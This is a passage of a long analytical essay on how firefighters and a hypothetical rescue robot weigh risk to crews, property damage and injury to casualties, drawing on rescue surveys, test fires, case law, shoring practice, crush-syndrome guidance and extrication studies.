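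Brennan argues that crews can't reliably tell which buildings are empty. In October 2010, firefighters in Oak Park, Illinois, rescued a teenage boy from a building reported as vacant, and a Baltimore crew saved a homeless man who had sheltered in a rowhouse. Brennan also discusses a fire in Homewood, Illinois, where a firefighter died after a report that an 84-year-old man was trapped. Federal investigators recommended a survival profile before entry. Brennan thinks a crew with a believable report of someone inside has to go in and search, even when the house is full of smoke.

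Salka is blunter in *The Fire Scene*, calling it ridiculous to think that officers can work out from the street who is alive inside. He also objects that the ten-minute limit rests on old studies, one of which used laboratory mice. He argues that officers already consider the time of day, the type of building and signs of people, and that they should then search the worst-affected areas first. In his view, the survival profile only adds a reason to give up early.

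Marsar and his critics both want officers to assess the building first, and neither side would risk a crew for someone who is certainly dead. They disagree about what to do when death is likely but uncertain, and about whether officers can judge that likelihood at all. Marsar admitted that the national databases did not record successful rescues at the time.

### What the rescue records show

A group of American firefighters has since started the Firefighter Rescue Survey, which asks crews to describe each rescue they make. In *Applying Analytics to Fireground Rescue*, Phan and Brodin (2026) analysed 5,074 reports received by 1 January 2026. When crews began searching before knockdown, the point at which they had the main body of the fire under control, 69% of the people they found survived. The figure was 62% when the search began during knockdown and 44% when it began afterwards.

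The results for severe fires surprised the survey's organisers. Fire Engineering's *Fire Conditions vs. Victim Survival*, based on an earlier release of more than 3,000 reports, gives a survival rate of 34% when over three quarters of the building appeared from outside to be on fire. When there was fire at the victim's location, 236 of 498 people (47%) survived.

These reports show that crews have brought people out alive from buildings that were mostly alight, which refutes the rule that such buildings always have a "zero survivability profile". Biased reporting can exaggerate how often this happens, but even one such rescue disproves the rule. A robot's designer should not treat the extent of visible flame as proof that everyone inside is dead.

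Programming the robot to assume a one-in-three chance that someone is alive would be just as wrong. Firefighters choose whether to take part in the survey, and they may be more willing to describe a rescue that succeeded. More importantly, the survey covers only people whom somebody found. A crew that searches an empty house has no rescue to report, and neither does a crew that stays outside while someone dies. Suppose crews attend 1,000 houses, each mostly on fire, and they bring out and report 20 people, seven of whom live. The survey would show 35% survival, although crews had saved someone at fewer than one house in a hundred.

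Crews don't choose at random when to start a search, which further weakens the comparison of early and late searches. They can get in early when the fire is smaller, the way in is clearer or enough firefighters have arrived, and each of these may also help the victim. Fire Engineering's *Search and Rescue by the Numbers*, which covers the first 1,172 reports, includes 39 people found in buildings that were over three quarters alight, of whom 15 lived. Crews reached the survivors in about four and a half minutes on average, and those who died in about thirty-four and a half. Speed probably helped, but the people whom crews could reach quickly may also have been in less dangerous places.

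The survival rates also depend on which reports are in the sample. In that first release, survival was 60% for searches begun before knockdown and 34% for those begun after it. Both figures have since risen by about ten percentage points, more likely because the mix of reports changed than because people's chances suddenly improved. Phan and Brodin's sample also includes people who could get themselves out, of whom 98% survived, and people standing on balconies. Some of these people may not have needed a crew to enter. Phan and Brodin acknowledge the voluntary sample and the risk of faulty memory, but they still call rescue time a "critical determinant of survival", which these comparisons can't establish.

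Bystanders' reports are also uncertain. In the first release, 28% of their reports about victims were wrong, and in 41 cases people said that everyone was out when someone was still inside. The survey leaves out fires where people reported a victim but nobody was inside, because there was no rescue to report. CDC's *Career Firefighter Seriously Injured During Search Operations in a Residential Structure Fire* (2025) describes one such fire in Oregon. Several people, including an occupant who said she was the mother, told crews that a child was trapped, but nobody was inside. Two firefighters went in without a hose, and a flashover burned one of them over 45% of his body.

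### What the test fires add

Experimental fires avoid the selection problem because researchers can measure conditions in every room, whether or not rescuers would have found anyone there. Firehouse's *Research Corner* (2019) summarises 25 fires that the Fire Safety Research Institute set in a furnished single-storey house. The researchers put instruments at five places where a person might be and calculated a person's exposure up to when a fire crew would arrive, between five and a half and seven minutes.

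They expressed each exposure as a fractional effective dose, which accumulates as a person stays in the heat or breathes the gases. A dose of 1.0 for heat, or 3.0 for toxic gas on the scale they used, would kill half the population. In all 25 fires, anyone in the room where the fire started would have died before the crew arrived, and the heat just outside that room also exceeded the survivable limit. Elsewhere in the house people could still be alive. Toxic gas was worse higher up, so a simulated victim on a bed in an open room down the hall received the largest dose of gas, even though another victim was nearer the fire.

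This seems to contradict the survey, in which nearly half the people with fire at their location survived. A likely explanation is that firefighters recorded what was burning when they found the person. The fire may have only just reached the room from elsewhere, or been small. The test fires, by contrast, were severe enough to flash over before a crew could act.

NFPA's (2024) draft chapter on search, based on 21 more of the institute's test fires, lists four influences on survival: distance from the fire, height in the room, length of exposure, and whether something such as a closed door isolates the person. In the survey, survival was 84% behind a closed door and 60% without one. A survival profile therefore applies to a single room rather than a whole building. Someone in the bedroom opposite may have a good chance even when the profile for the burning bedroom is "zero", and an officer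 in the street can't see most of the doors. Even so, the draft describes the first search as a search for "savable victims" without defining "savable".

FSRI's *New Report on Search & Rescue Tactics in Single-Story Homes* (2026), which adds ten experiments, warns that conditions in rooms far from the fire can keep getting worse after crews have controlled it, so being far from the fire is less safe than it sounds. The institute also found that a well-aimed hose stream from outside rapidly improved conditions inside. This makes the choice that Marsar and Salka argued over less stark. A crew of three or four may still have to choose, but with enough people, some can put water on the fire through a window while others go in to search. According to the NFPA draft, good coordination should prevent any delay to the search.

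### A worked calculation

American investigators continue to ask for a risk-benefit analysis before crews enter, as CDC did in a report of December 2025. Writing out a simple one shows which quantities a commander has to judge. Let *p* be the chance that someone is inside, and *s* the chance that this person is still alive. Let *b* be the amount by which entering now raises a living victim's chance of survival, compared with controlling the fire first. Finally, let *c* be the number of extra firefighter deaths to expect from entering now. If every life counts equally, entering saves more lives than it costs when

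*p × s × b > c*

Suppose a house is burning heavily and two firefighters are ready to go in. Each has a 1 in 200 chance of dying, so *c* is 0.010, or ten deaths in 1,000 such entries. All the figures here are invented, and the crew's risk is deliberately high.

| What the crew knows | Someone inside (*p*) | Still alive (*s*) | Gain from entering (*b*) | Lives saved per 1,000 fires | Firefighters lost per 1,000 fires |
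|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour says a man is in bed | 60% | 20% | 25 points | 30 | 10 |
| Nothing suggests that anyone is home | 5% | 20% | 25 points | 2.5 | 10 |
| Same neighbour, but dense smoke down to the floor | 60% | 4% | 25 points | 6 | 10 |
| A car in the drive and nobody outside | 15% | 20% | 25 points | 7.5 | 10 |
| The same car, but the crew first puts water through a window | 15% | 20% | 22 points | 6.6 | 4 |

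The first two rows have the same fire and crew, and differ only in the chance that someone is inside. In one row, entering saves three times as many lives as it loses, and in the other it saves a quarter as many. With these figures, the break-even point is a 20% chance that someone is inside. Nobody on the scene can tell a 15% chance from a 25% chance by looking at a house, and the neighbour may be wrong, as the mother in Oregon was.

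The third row is Marsar's case, where someone is probably inside but is unlikely to be alive. "Savable" combines *s* and *b*, because a crew has no reason to take a large risk now for a living person they could rescue just as well five minutes later. The last row shows why outside water can matter so much. Waiting a short time is slightly worse for the victim but makes entry safer, and the break-even chance that someone is inside falls from 20% to about 9%.

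The formula also requires a moral choice about how heavily to weigh a firefighter's death against a resident's. NFPA 1500's explanatory notes describe the risk to firefighters as the most important factor in choosing a strategy, while the NFPA draft on search calls search and rescue "paramount". A department that counted a firefighter's death twice as heavily as a resident's would need a 40% chance that someone was inside before it sent a crew into this house. A department that thought firefighters had accepted extra danger by taking the job might send a crew in at 10%, and Phoenix's phrase "a lot" is compatible with either threshold.

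Commanders don't do this arithmetic at the scene, and it would be of little use because the inputs are guesses. A fire service could improve the guesses by recording, for every building fire, whether anyone was inside when the first crew arrived, what bystanders had reported, and where each person was, alive or dead. The record would have to include searches of empty buildings. The Firefighter Rescue Survey leaves these out, so it can't be used to estimate *p*, however many rescues it collects.

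### Sending a robot instead

A robot removes most of the risk to the crew, but somebody may still have to carry it to the building and force a door. CDC's *Career firefighter dies and another injured while performing rapid intervention team tasks* (2025) describes a Houston warehouse fire at which the commander had ordered everyone to stay outside. A wall collapsed during work on the doors and killed a firefighter.

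The written rules give little help with the risks that remain. Apart from cautions about property, they limit only the danger to firefighters, so read literally, they would allow a robot into any building with the slightest chance of a living person inside. NFPA 1500's notes make the commander responsible for everyone whose safety the operation affects, but the four risk principles don't include those people. The rest of this argument is inference, since none of these rules was written for machines.

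A firefighter's wish to stay alive also protects other people. A firefighter who won't walk on a weak floor protects anyone underneath it, and one who might burn in a flashover has a strong reason to control the doors and leave when the smoke changes. In Oregon, the occupants had tried to air the house before the crews arrived, which helped cause the flashover. A robot that left the front door open could help cause one in the same way, and although the rescuers would lose only equipment, a person sheltering down the hall could die.

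The robot can also do harm by failing. After a collapse, a survivor may be in a void, a space left inside the ruined structure, with only one narrow way in. A robot that gets stuck in that entrance blocks the rescuers behind it. If the robot stops in a burning house, a crew may go in because its operator wants it back, or because its last pictures appeared to show a person. The crew would then face the danger the robot was supposed to spare them, in a building that was in worse condition than before.

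The calculation must therefore include the deaths that the robot's entry might cause. In the house where nothing suggests that anyone is home, if a slow robot raised a living victim's chance of survival by ten percentage points instead of 25, it would save one life in 1,000 such fires. If it also caused two deaths in those 1,000 fires, through spreading fire, falling debris or a crew going in to retrieve it, the fire service should leave it outside. These figures are also invented, but they show that a cheap, replaceable robot is not always worth sending.

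Designers would do better to restore the missing caution by stating the harms to people directly than by making the robot value itself highly. For example, they could require the robot to close doors behind it and to stop before it enters a passage that it could block. Making the robot value itself highly would be a poor substitute, because robots and people are vulnerable to different things. Carbon monoxide doesn't hurt a robot, and a robot strong enough to survive a falling ceiling could bring one down on somebody without endangering itself. The robot would also avoid places where only it was at risk.

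A robot may be more useful for finding out what the commander doesn't know. If it can look into a bedroom without feeding the fire, it can check whether someone is there, which the commander would otherwise have to guess. It can also measure heat and gas at the height of a bed or the floor, which no officer can do from the street. But a person's chance of survival depends on their whole exposure to heat and gas, and the robot measures conditions only after it arrives. A room that is clear now may have been full of poisonous smoke ten minutes earlier. The readings could justify sending a crew to someone everyone had assumed dead, but they would be much weaker grounds for deciding that someone the robot had not found, or who did not move, could not be saved.

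The commander can decide whether the robot enters the building, but the same question comes up at every closed door inside. The robot could check some conditions itself, such as a temperature limit or whether it has room to turn round. It takes judgement to decide whether the chance of a living person behind the door justifies letting air into the fire. The robot should leave that decision to a person unless the fire service has settled it in advance for that kind of door.

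## Breaking doors, walls and vehicles to reach someone

A commander who sends a crew or a robot through a locked door usually has to damage someone else's property. British and American law give rescuers wide permission to do this but little guidance on how much damage is right. Crews rely on practical skill to judge that, and in a collapsed building they use the same skill to keep the rest of the structure from coming down.

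### What the law permits

In England and Wales, section 44 of the *Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004* allows an authorised employee of a fire authority to do "anything he reasonably believes to be necessary" to deal with a fire, to rescue people from a road accident, or to carry out the authority's functions in another emergency. This includes entering premises by force and breaking into a vehicle without the owner's consent. According to the *Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 Explanatory Notes*, the 1947 power that this replaced covered only fires.

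A firefighter who smashes an expensive front door beside an open window has probably done something unnecessary, but the Act gives no test for deciding. It allows crews to limit the damage they cause but doesn't require them to. Parliament set much stricter limits for officers who investigate a fire's cause, and left such limits out of the rescue power. Investigating officers need a magistrate's warrant to force their way in, may not destroy a sample unless the investigation requires it, and must leave an empty building as secure as they found it.

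The wording is also hard to apply to robots, because it gives the power to an employee who is authorised in writing and holds a reasonable belief. A firefighter who looks through the robot's camera and orders it through a door holds that belief, but perhaps nobody does if the robot chooses the door itself. A fire service would want legal advice before allowing a robot to make that choice.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment normally requires officials to get a warrant before they enter a home. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that firefighters can enter a burning building without one. For other emergencies, the leading cases concern the police. In the most recent, *Case v. Montana* (2026), a man threatened suicide on the phone to his ex-girlfriend, who then heard a pop and silence. Officers knocked, shouted through an open window, saw an empty holster and an apparent note, and went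 in about 40 minutes after arriving. The Court upheld the entry because they had an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that he was seriously injured or soon would be. They did not need probable cause, the standard for criminal searches, but they could search only as far as the emergency and their own safety required.

When the man burst out of a closet holding what looked like a gun, one of the officers shot him. The man recovered. Justice Sotomayor warned in a separate opinion that entering can itself endanger a person in crisis. Justice Gorsuch traced the rule to the common law, under which anyone may enter another's property to prevent serious harm, but not in a way a reasonable person would think unnecessary. This standard is the closest the opinions come to limiting damage, and an engineer can't turn it into a number.

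### Who pays

Someone who damages property out of necessity sometimes has to pay for it, but the defendant in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853) did not. On 24 December 1849, as fire spread through San Francisco, the town's chief magistrate, John Geary, blew up a house to stop it. The owners were still carrying out their goods and could have saved more if he had waited. A trial court awarded them $7,500, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the award because the house would have burned anyway and waiting for owners to empty their houses would often make demolition useless. Geary would have been liable if there had been no apparent or actual necessity. The judges admitted that their rule would cause hardship and hoped the legislature would arrange compensation.

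In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (Supreme Court of Minnesota, 1910), a steamship had finished unloading at Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock by replacing worn lines, and the waves pounded it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that this was good seamanship but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship in a way that damaged the dock. Two judges dissented, arguing that the damage was an accident if a careful master was caught by a storm, and that liability should not depend on whether he replaced the lines.

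A crew that cuts through a neighbour's undamaged wall to reach a trapped person falls somewhere between the two cases. Like the dock, the wall posed no danger and would have survived if left alone, but the crew is protecting other people, as Geary was, and gains nothing for itself.

American courts have mostly sided with public authorities in comparable police cases. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), officers fired dozens of tear gas canisters into a print shop where an armed fugitive had barricaded himself, and the owner put his losses at more than $60,000. The court held that the Constitution does not require compensation when officers destroy property reasonably and in the necessary defence of public safety. The owner's lawyer had accepted that his proposed rule would require the government to pay even for property it destroyed to rescue people whom criminals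 had buried alive, so a ruling for the owner could have applied to rescue work too.

The judges quoted the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, who thought paying for all such losses would soon exhaust the public finances. The Institute for Justice's *Public Benefit Private Burden* (2026) concludes that governments could easily afford it, though the institute represents the shop's owner. On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear his case. Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) reports that two justices called the wider issue an "open question". It adds that his insurer had also refused to pay, because policies often exclude damage by the government.

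London Fire Brigade's *Gaining access in an emergency* explains that the brigade arranges for a contractor to board up the premises, and that the owner or responsible person normally pays for this emergency repair. If a robot's designers count only the fire service's costs, breaking most doors will seem to cost nothing.

### At the door

The firefighters' slogan "try before you pry" means turning the handle before reaching for a tool. NFCC's *Gain access or entry* makes this part of a longer sequence. Crews confirm that they are at the right address, decide how urgent the entry is and whether it is lawful, and check the doors and windows. If a life depends on speed, they may act at once. Otherwise they look for a less damaging way in, and at secured industrial sites NFCC advises them to look for codes or keys before using force.

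Looking around first can also be quicker. NFCC's guidance on building fires warns against working on a locked door when a nearby window opens into the same room. One firefighter can often climb through a window and unlock the door for the rest.

At a fire, crews also prefer an opening they can close again. A door forced at the lock will usually still swing shut, but a broken window stays open and feeds air to the fire. According to TheBigRedGuide, a trade publication, whoever forces the door must also control it, and crews have an average of 100 seconds after making an opening to get water onto the fire before flashover becomes a real danger. That time varies with the size of the room, the fuel, and the distance from the opening to the fire. In the UK armed forces' drill, set out in DFRMO's *BA Search Procedures* (2014), firefighters spray the door, work out which way it opens and take up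 protected positions before opening it.

This is why crews coordinate ventilation with applying water. NFCC's *Tactical ventilation* says that well-planned ventilation saves lives and reduces damage, but opening a roof before the hose is ready can make matters worse. A robot that forces a door but carries no water would start the 100 seconds with no way to stop the fire.

Protecting belongings comes second to saving lives. The archived guidance in NFCC's *Fires and firefighting* (2023) lists the usual measures: removing or covering valuables, closing doors, and using as little water as necessary. It also instructs crews to secure the scene and preserve evidence of how the fire started. These aims can conflict, since a crew that drags out a smouldering sofa to save the carpet may destroy the burn pattern an investigator needs. Experienced crews move what they must and remember or photograph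 where it was. HIWFRS's *Persons Locked In or Out* (2024), the guidance used in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight, instructs crews to secure the property or hand it to a responsible person when they leave.

Crews treat a car much the same way. They try every door, and if they have to break a window, they choose one away from the casualty. Before cutting the roof posts, they strip off the plastic trim, because many cars have pressurised gas cylinders for the side airbags behind it. Cutting into a cylinder could injure the casualty.

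### Cutting into a damaged building

When a crew cuts or lifts any part of a collapsed building, the load on that part shifts elsewhere in the structure, and this danger matters far more than the cost of the wall.

Suppose a six-metre floor beam carries 1,200 kg, spread evenly, and rests on a wall at each end and a post in the middle. If the beam is in one piece and the supports don't sink, standard beam theory puts 750 kg on the post and 225 kg on each wall. Cutting out the post raises the load on each wall to 600 kg and quadruples the beam's greatest bending moment, which determines whether the beam snaps. A cracked wall that was holding 225 kg may fail under 600 kg, even though it is three metres from the cut.

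Rescuers usually put in temporary supports (shoring) before they make a hole (breaching), though practice varies between services and buildings.

1. Read the structure. The team works out what held the building up before, and what is holding it up now, which may be a wardrobe or a heap of rubble. The archived guidance in NFCC's *Fires in the built environment* (2023) adds looking for signs of further collapse, setting cordons and keeping a safe way out. Someone watches for movement throughout.
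2. Shut off the gas, electricity and water, and test the air.
3. Find the person. The team stops all machinery, calls out and listens, because a few minutes of silence can save hours of cutting in the wrong place.
4. Choose the route that removes the least structure. An existing gap is best, then a door or light partition, then a wall or slab away from columns, corners and the ends of beams.
5. Put in the shores, working forward from ground that is already safe. Rescuers tighten the wedges until each post is snug and stop before it lifts anything, since pushing a damaged floor back up can break it. A post that takes over the 750 kg in the example also delivers it to a small patch of the floor below, so that floor may need shoring first.
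6. Drill a small inspection hole. Through it the team can look for a person, pipes or cables directly behind the wall, and test the air in the void.
7. Cut a small opening and enlarge it only if necessary, keeping the pieces from falling on the person. In concrete, rescuers look for steel cables under tension, which can whip out when cut and leave the slab much weaker.
8. Stop after each cut. The team checks the cracks, the wedges and the shores before making another. If it lifts a slab, it packs timber underneath as the slab rises, so that a failed jack drops it by a centimetre or two and not onto someone's chest.

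Timber shores are popular partly because a well-made one gives warning before it fails. The wedges crush and the wood creaks, and a rescuer can hear that from inside the hole. Unreinforced brickwork may fail with almost no warning.

Urgency can override much of this. If the person behind the wall is bleeding to death, a team may put in one post where it would have liked six. How many precautions it can skip depends on the building and on what would happen to the rescuers and anyone else trapped nearby if the team guessed wrong.

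### Three buildings

Suppose a smoke alarm is sounding in a locked flat, nobody answers, and the crew can't see or smell smoke. The door might cost £1,000, and the British government values preventing a death at roughly £2 million when it appraises road safety schemes, so on cost alone even a small chance of saving someone would justify breaking the door. But the crew can also spend five minutes looking for an open window or a neighbour with a key.

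Suppose there are 1,000 such calls, and five minutes of checking spares 700 of the doors, saving £700,000. At two of the calls someone inside is in danger, and the delay lowers that person's chance of survival by ten percentage points. The expected loss is 0.2 lives, or £400,000 at £2 million per life. This is less than the saving, so the crew should check first. If four people were in danger, the loss would be £800,000 and the crew should go straight in. If smoke were coming under the door and 50 people were in danger, the loss would be £10 million. These numbers are invented, apart from the value of a life, but they show why crews briefly check a quiet flat before breaking in and skip the check when there is smoke.

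In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Fire Commissioner (25 009 960)* (2025), firefighters traced a water leak to a flat and broke the door because they were worried about an electrical fire and about someone lying incapacitated inside. The resident was asleep. The leak came from her flat, but she and the brigade disagreed about whether the crew had properly tried to wake her or considered another way in. The ombudsman left the question of compensation to the courts and doubted that an investigation could settle who was right. In another London case, *London Fire Commissioner (24 022 887)* (2025), a miscommunication between teams led the crew to think there might be an emergency. They knocked and phoned, and broke in when they got no reply. A robot given the same wrong information would have made the same mistake, even if it had tried every door handle first.

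When a crew hears a voice behind a wall, it knows that someone is there and alive, and the owner's objection to losing the wall deserves no weight. The rescue is more urgent than the one at the flat, but the crew may need to go more slowly because a careless cut could kill the person it is trying to reach. It first has to ask the person where they are lying and whether anyone is with them, shore the ceiling, and drill the inspection hole. How quickly a crew starts breaking things is therefore a poor measure of its urgency.

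When the roof of Notre-Dame in Paris caught fire on 15 April 2019, staff got everyone out, and the firefighters tried to save the building itself. The fire then reached the north tower, where the bells hang in a timber frame. General Jean-Claude Gallet, who commanded the Paris Fire Brigade, feared that the bells would fall and bring down the tower and much of the cathedral. He sent crews up into the tower. They stopped the fire, and nobody died.

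The American rules on risk allow crews to take only limited risk for savable property, and climbing a burning tower is hard to call a limited risk. Gallet evidently thought this building was worth more danger than a warehouse. Many people would agree, though they might not if the tower had fallen on his crews. The outcome doesn't prove that he judged the odds correctly.

The building's value also changed what counted as acceptable damage. Breaking a window to let out smoke does little harm in a burning house, but in a cathedral the glass may be medieval. When Donald Trump suggested dropping water from aircraft, the French civil security service replied that this could bring down the whole structure. With no lives to save inside, firefighters and others were able to carry out the relic venerated as the crown of thorns while the building was still burning. A robot programmed to save people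 first and objects only once the fire was out would have left the relic inside.

### What a robot could measure

A robot can check several of these rules well, perhaps better than a tired firefighter. It can compare its position with the address, press the handle and record whether the door moved, photograph a room before disturbing it, and keep the door to a burning room closed until a crew confirms water is ready. Such records would have helped settle the argument over the sleeping resident. In a collapse, it could require an inspection hole before any larger cut, and stop if a sensor on a shore showed the load changing or a crack widening by more than a set amount.

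A crack gauge shows movement only after it has begun, which is too late in brickwork that fails suddenly. The robot also can't directly measure whether a wall is carrying the floor above. It has to infer this from the direction of the joists, the thickness of the wall and what it can see through an inspection hole. After a collapse, even a partition that was not designed to carry weight may be doing so. If the robot can't tell, the safe default is to treat the wall as load-bearing and ask someone.

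Other rules look as simple but have open-ended exceptions. A robot should close doors behind it, unless a hose runs through the doorway or the crew inside needs that way out. It should not break a window before water is ready, unless someone is trapped at that window with no other exit. It should shore before it cuts, unless the person will die before the shoring is finished and the cut is unlikely to move anything.

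It is harder to give a robot the sense of proportion that rescuers use to decide how long to look for a key, when cutting one post will do instead of six, and how much more care a medieval window deserves than a modern one. Putting a numerical penalty on each kind of damage would not solve this, because choosing the numbers takes the same judgement. A fire service could instead set a damage limit for each job. In a quiet flat, the robot might be allowed to force one lock. Where a voice had been confirmed, it might be allowed to cut any partition that an engineer had cleared. A person would have to approve anything else. The limit would need to change if the robot heard a cough in the quiet flat, since a firefighter would then stop worrying about the door at once. The robot therefore needs either a reliable way to recognise the cough or a person listening who can raise the limit.

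## Injuring a person in order to free them

Rescuers who reach a trapped person may have to injure them to get them out. Lifting a slab off someone's legs can stop their heart, and occasionally rescuers have to cut off an arm. The medical advice on extrication (freeing trapped people and bringing them out) contains more numbers than the rules on risk or property damage. But many of these are expert opinion, and respected bodies give conflicting instructions for the same casualty.

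### Why lifting the weight can kill

A heavy weight on a thigh cuts off the blood supply to the muscle. Without oxygen, muscle cells begin to die and leak potassium, acid and myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen. While the weight stays on, most of these substances stay in the leg, and the person may talk normally. When rescuers lift the weight, blood returns to the damaged muscle and carries the potassium and acid to the heart. Enough potassium can disrupt the heart's rhythm or stop the heart. Fluid also leaks from the bloodstream into the swelling leg, so blood pressure drops. Over the following days, the myoglobin can damage the kidneys. Doctors call these effects crush syndrome.

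The risk rises with the amount of muscle, the force and the time. According to *Amputation in crush syndrome*, a case report, muscle usually tolerates about two hours without blood, starts to change between four and six, and dies after that. INSARAG's *The Medical Management of the Entrapped Patient with Crush Syndrome* (2023), written for the international teams that search collapsed buildings, warns that one hour can be enough, and that a person's own weight on a hard floor can do it. Teams that follow this guidance work in roughly this order:

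1. Assume that anyone trapped in a collapse has some crush injury, even if their pulse and blood pressure are normal, and start treatment on reaching them.
2. Put in a drip and give an adult 1 to 1.5 litres an hour of warm, potassium-free fluid for the first two hours. This prepares the circulation for the fluid it will lose into the leg, and protects the kidneys.
3. Get the stretcher, the way out and the transport ready before anyone lifts the weight.
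4. Shortly before the lift, give extra fluid and a dose of sodium bicarbonate, which counteracts the acid.
5. Lift at a moment the rescuers and medical staff have agreed, and watch for signs of high potassium.

Sever and Vanholder (2012), in *Recommendations for the Management of Crush Victims in Mass Disasters*, give a similar dose of intravenous fluid, one litre an hour, halved if the extrication takes more than two hours. They advise starting the drip before release to prevent "rescue death", in which the victim dies soon after being freed.

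British advice now puts these steps in a different order. In *Consensus Statement on the Pre-Hospital Management of Crush Injury*, Wood, Cowburn and colleagues (2025) prioritise the earliest safe release and allow fluids only if they don't delay it. Their example is a fit 80 kg adult with a lorry wheel across one thigh, whom the crew will free about 90 minutes after the accident. They would give him half a litre over ten minutes. At INSARAG's rate, he could have had 1.5 to 2.25 litres by the time he was freed, if someone had started the drip at once. *Unexpected shock in a fallen older adult* records that British ambulance crews previously gave two litres straight away. JRCALC (2025), the committee that writes their guidelines, revised the dose in December 2025 to match the new statement.

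Much of the disagreement arises because each group has different casualties in mind. Earthquake victims may lie under rubble for days, and those with severe bleeding often die before help arrives. A man trapped under a lorry may still be bleeding, and giving him litres of saline can make his blood clot less well. The amount of muscle damage also differs. In *Crush injuries to the lower limbs at a major UK trauma centre*, a blood marker of muscle damage peaked at 1,620 units per litre, against 278,000 in patients from the Sichuan earthquake.

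The best evidence for giving large volumes of fluid concerns the kidneys. Wood and colleagues cite a study of 638 patients from the 2003 Bam earthquake in Iran, in which patients who escaped kidney injury had received about four litres a day, while those who developed it had received 2.8. Among the most severely injured, only more than six litres a day seemed to help. The study did not assign doses at random, and it provides little evidence on whether giving a litre before the lift protects the heart.

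Wood and colleagues also argue that dangerous potassium levels are uncommon, but the studies they cite support this only weakly. In the largest, 176 of 595 patients from Türkiye's 1999 Marmara earthquake, or 30%, reached hospital with potassium of 6 millimoles per litre or more, well above normal. For another study, of 135 patients, they report a mean of 5.6, a standard deviation of 1.3 and nobody above 6. Those three figures are almost impossible together, because a spread that wide would require some patients to have levels below 1.4. More importantly, a person whose heart stopped during the lift would never have reached hospital to give a blood sample. They do describe one cardiac arrest on release, in a 76-year-old woman who had trapped her arm in a handrail. Her heart stopped when an ambulance crew freed her, and she died that day. The British advice may well be right for British accidents,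 but the case for it rests more on bleeding and delay than on the potassium figures.

The documents also disagree about bicarbonate. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Crush Injury*, last reviewed in March 2026, no longer recommends it, but agrees with INSARAG that rescuers should not apply a tourniquet merely to keep the potassium out of the circulation.

Some people have to be freed before a drip can be set up. ANZCOR, the resuscitation committee for Australia and New Zealand, advises promptly removing any crushing weight from the head, neck, chest or abdomen, because the person may stop breathing. Release also can't wait if there is fire or rising water. A robot therefore needs a different default for a slab on someone's chest than for a pinned leg. If a leg has been pinned for five hours and a doctor is ten minutes away, the robot should ask before freeing it.

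### Cutting off a limb

Field amputation is the clearest case of injuring someone to save them, and teams treat it as a last resort. *Extreme Measures* (Macintyre, Kramer and colleagues, 2012) reproduces the international guidance, which accepts three reasons for amputating: the patient is about to die without treatment that is impossible where they lie, a hazard threatens the patient or the rescuers, or the team has reviewed every alternative and found no other way to free the person. The *Amputation SOP* (2022) of Great North Air Ambulance, a British helicopter service, also allows crews to amputate a dead person's limb if it blocks the only route to someone alive. It advises against amputation for a trapped patient whose heart has no electrical activity, because the operation would be futile.

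Under the international guidance, the decision to operate involves the treating clinician, the team's medical manager and leader, a representative of the local emergency authority and, where possible, the patient and family. If those people aren't available, the clinician should consult at least one other medical professional, even one from another team. A trained doctor, or another medical professional under a doctor's direct supervision, then operates. The British service asks for a second doctor's opinion by telephone if possible. JSOM's *PJ MED OPS Handbook 8th Ed* has American military pararescuers record a second medic's agreement with the name, date and time.

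Macintyre and colleagues describe a 25-year-old woman whose arm was trapped under slabs that were holding up the debris above her, so moving them could have killed her and the rescuers. Three doctors from several teams agreed to amputate. The operation took less than five minutes, and she left the field hospital three days later, able to walk. In another collapse, a beam crushed both legs of a man of about 50. Rescuers reached him more than 48 hours after the earthquake, when he was already in shock. Two teams agreed to amputate both legs, and he died three days later. His case does not show whether an earlier operation would have saved him.

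A ruined limb isn't enough reason to amputate at the scene of the entrapment. *Prehospital damage-control amputation and packed red blood cell transfusion* describes a man with both legs caught in an industrial roller. His doctors judged the legs beyond saving before they freed him, but the case report's timeline shows that they started to amputate three minutes after completing the extrication.

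None of the three indications includes a numerical threshold. Surgeons have scores for deciding whether a limb is worth saving, but according to the international guidance these are unrealistic in rubble, where the clinician may see only part of the limb. An investigator can check whether a second clinician agreed with the decision, but not whether the decision was right. Experience with such decisions is also limited. In a survey of 143 North American ambulance systems that Macintyre and colleagues cite, 13% reported a field amputation in the previous five years, and only two had a protocol.

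### How a rule about the spine failed

For decades, British firefighters learned to treat anyone hurt in a car crash as if they had a spinal injury until it was ruled out. They feared that a broken vertebra could shift and damage the spinal cord, paralysing a person who could still move. Crews therefore held the casualty's head still, cut away the roof or side of the car, and slid the person out on a long board. A typical extrication took about half an hour.

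The rule was based on the assumptions that spinal cord injuries were common enough to justify the delay and that cutting the car away kept the spine still. The emergency doctor Tim Nutbeam led the EXIT project, a set of ten British studies that tested both assumptions.

Nutbeam, Fenwick and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of the demographics, injury patterns and outcome data for patients*, used the national trauma registry to identify 63,625 people admitted to English hospitals after crashes between 2012 and 2018, of whom 6,983 had been trapped. Of the trapped patients, 464 had a spinal cord injury, half of them with another serious injury, while 3,699 had severe chest injuries. The paper's widely repeated figure is that cord injuries occurred in 0.71% of all extrications, or one in 141. Its own counts, 464 patients and 43,633 extrications, give 1.1%, or about one in 94. At either rate,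 most casualties had no cord injury, but crews were spending half an hour protecting them from one.

In the same data, 8.9% of trapped patients died, compared with 5.0% of the others. Serious crashes trap more people, so the difference doesn't prove that waiting killed them. After adjustment for age, injuries and other factors, the difference shrank from about four deaths per 100 patients to about 1.4. The study left out people who died at the scene, and it didn't compare short entrapments with long ones.

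The second assumption failed more clearly. For *Assessing spinal movement during four extrication methods* (2022), Nutbeam and colleagues fitted six healthy volunteers with motion sensors and recorded 230 extrications. When the volunteers climbed out by themselves, the maximum front-to-back movement of their necks averaged 2.6 mm. It averaged 5.2 mm when crews took them out through the open roof and 6.2 mm when crews lifted them quickly through the door. Climbing out took about six seconds, while the roof method took 54, not counting the time needed to cut off the roof.

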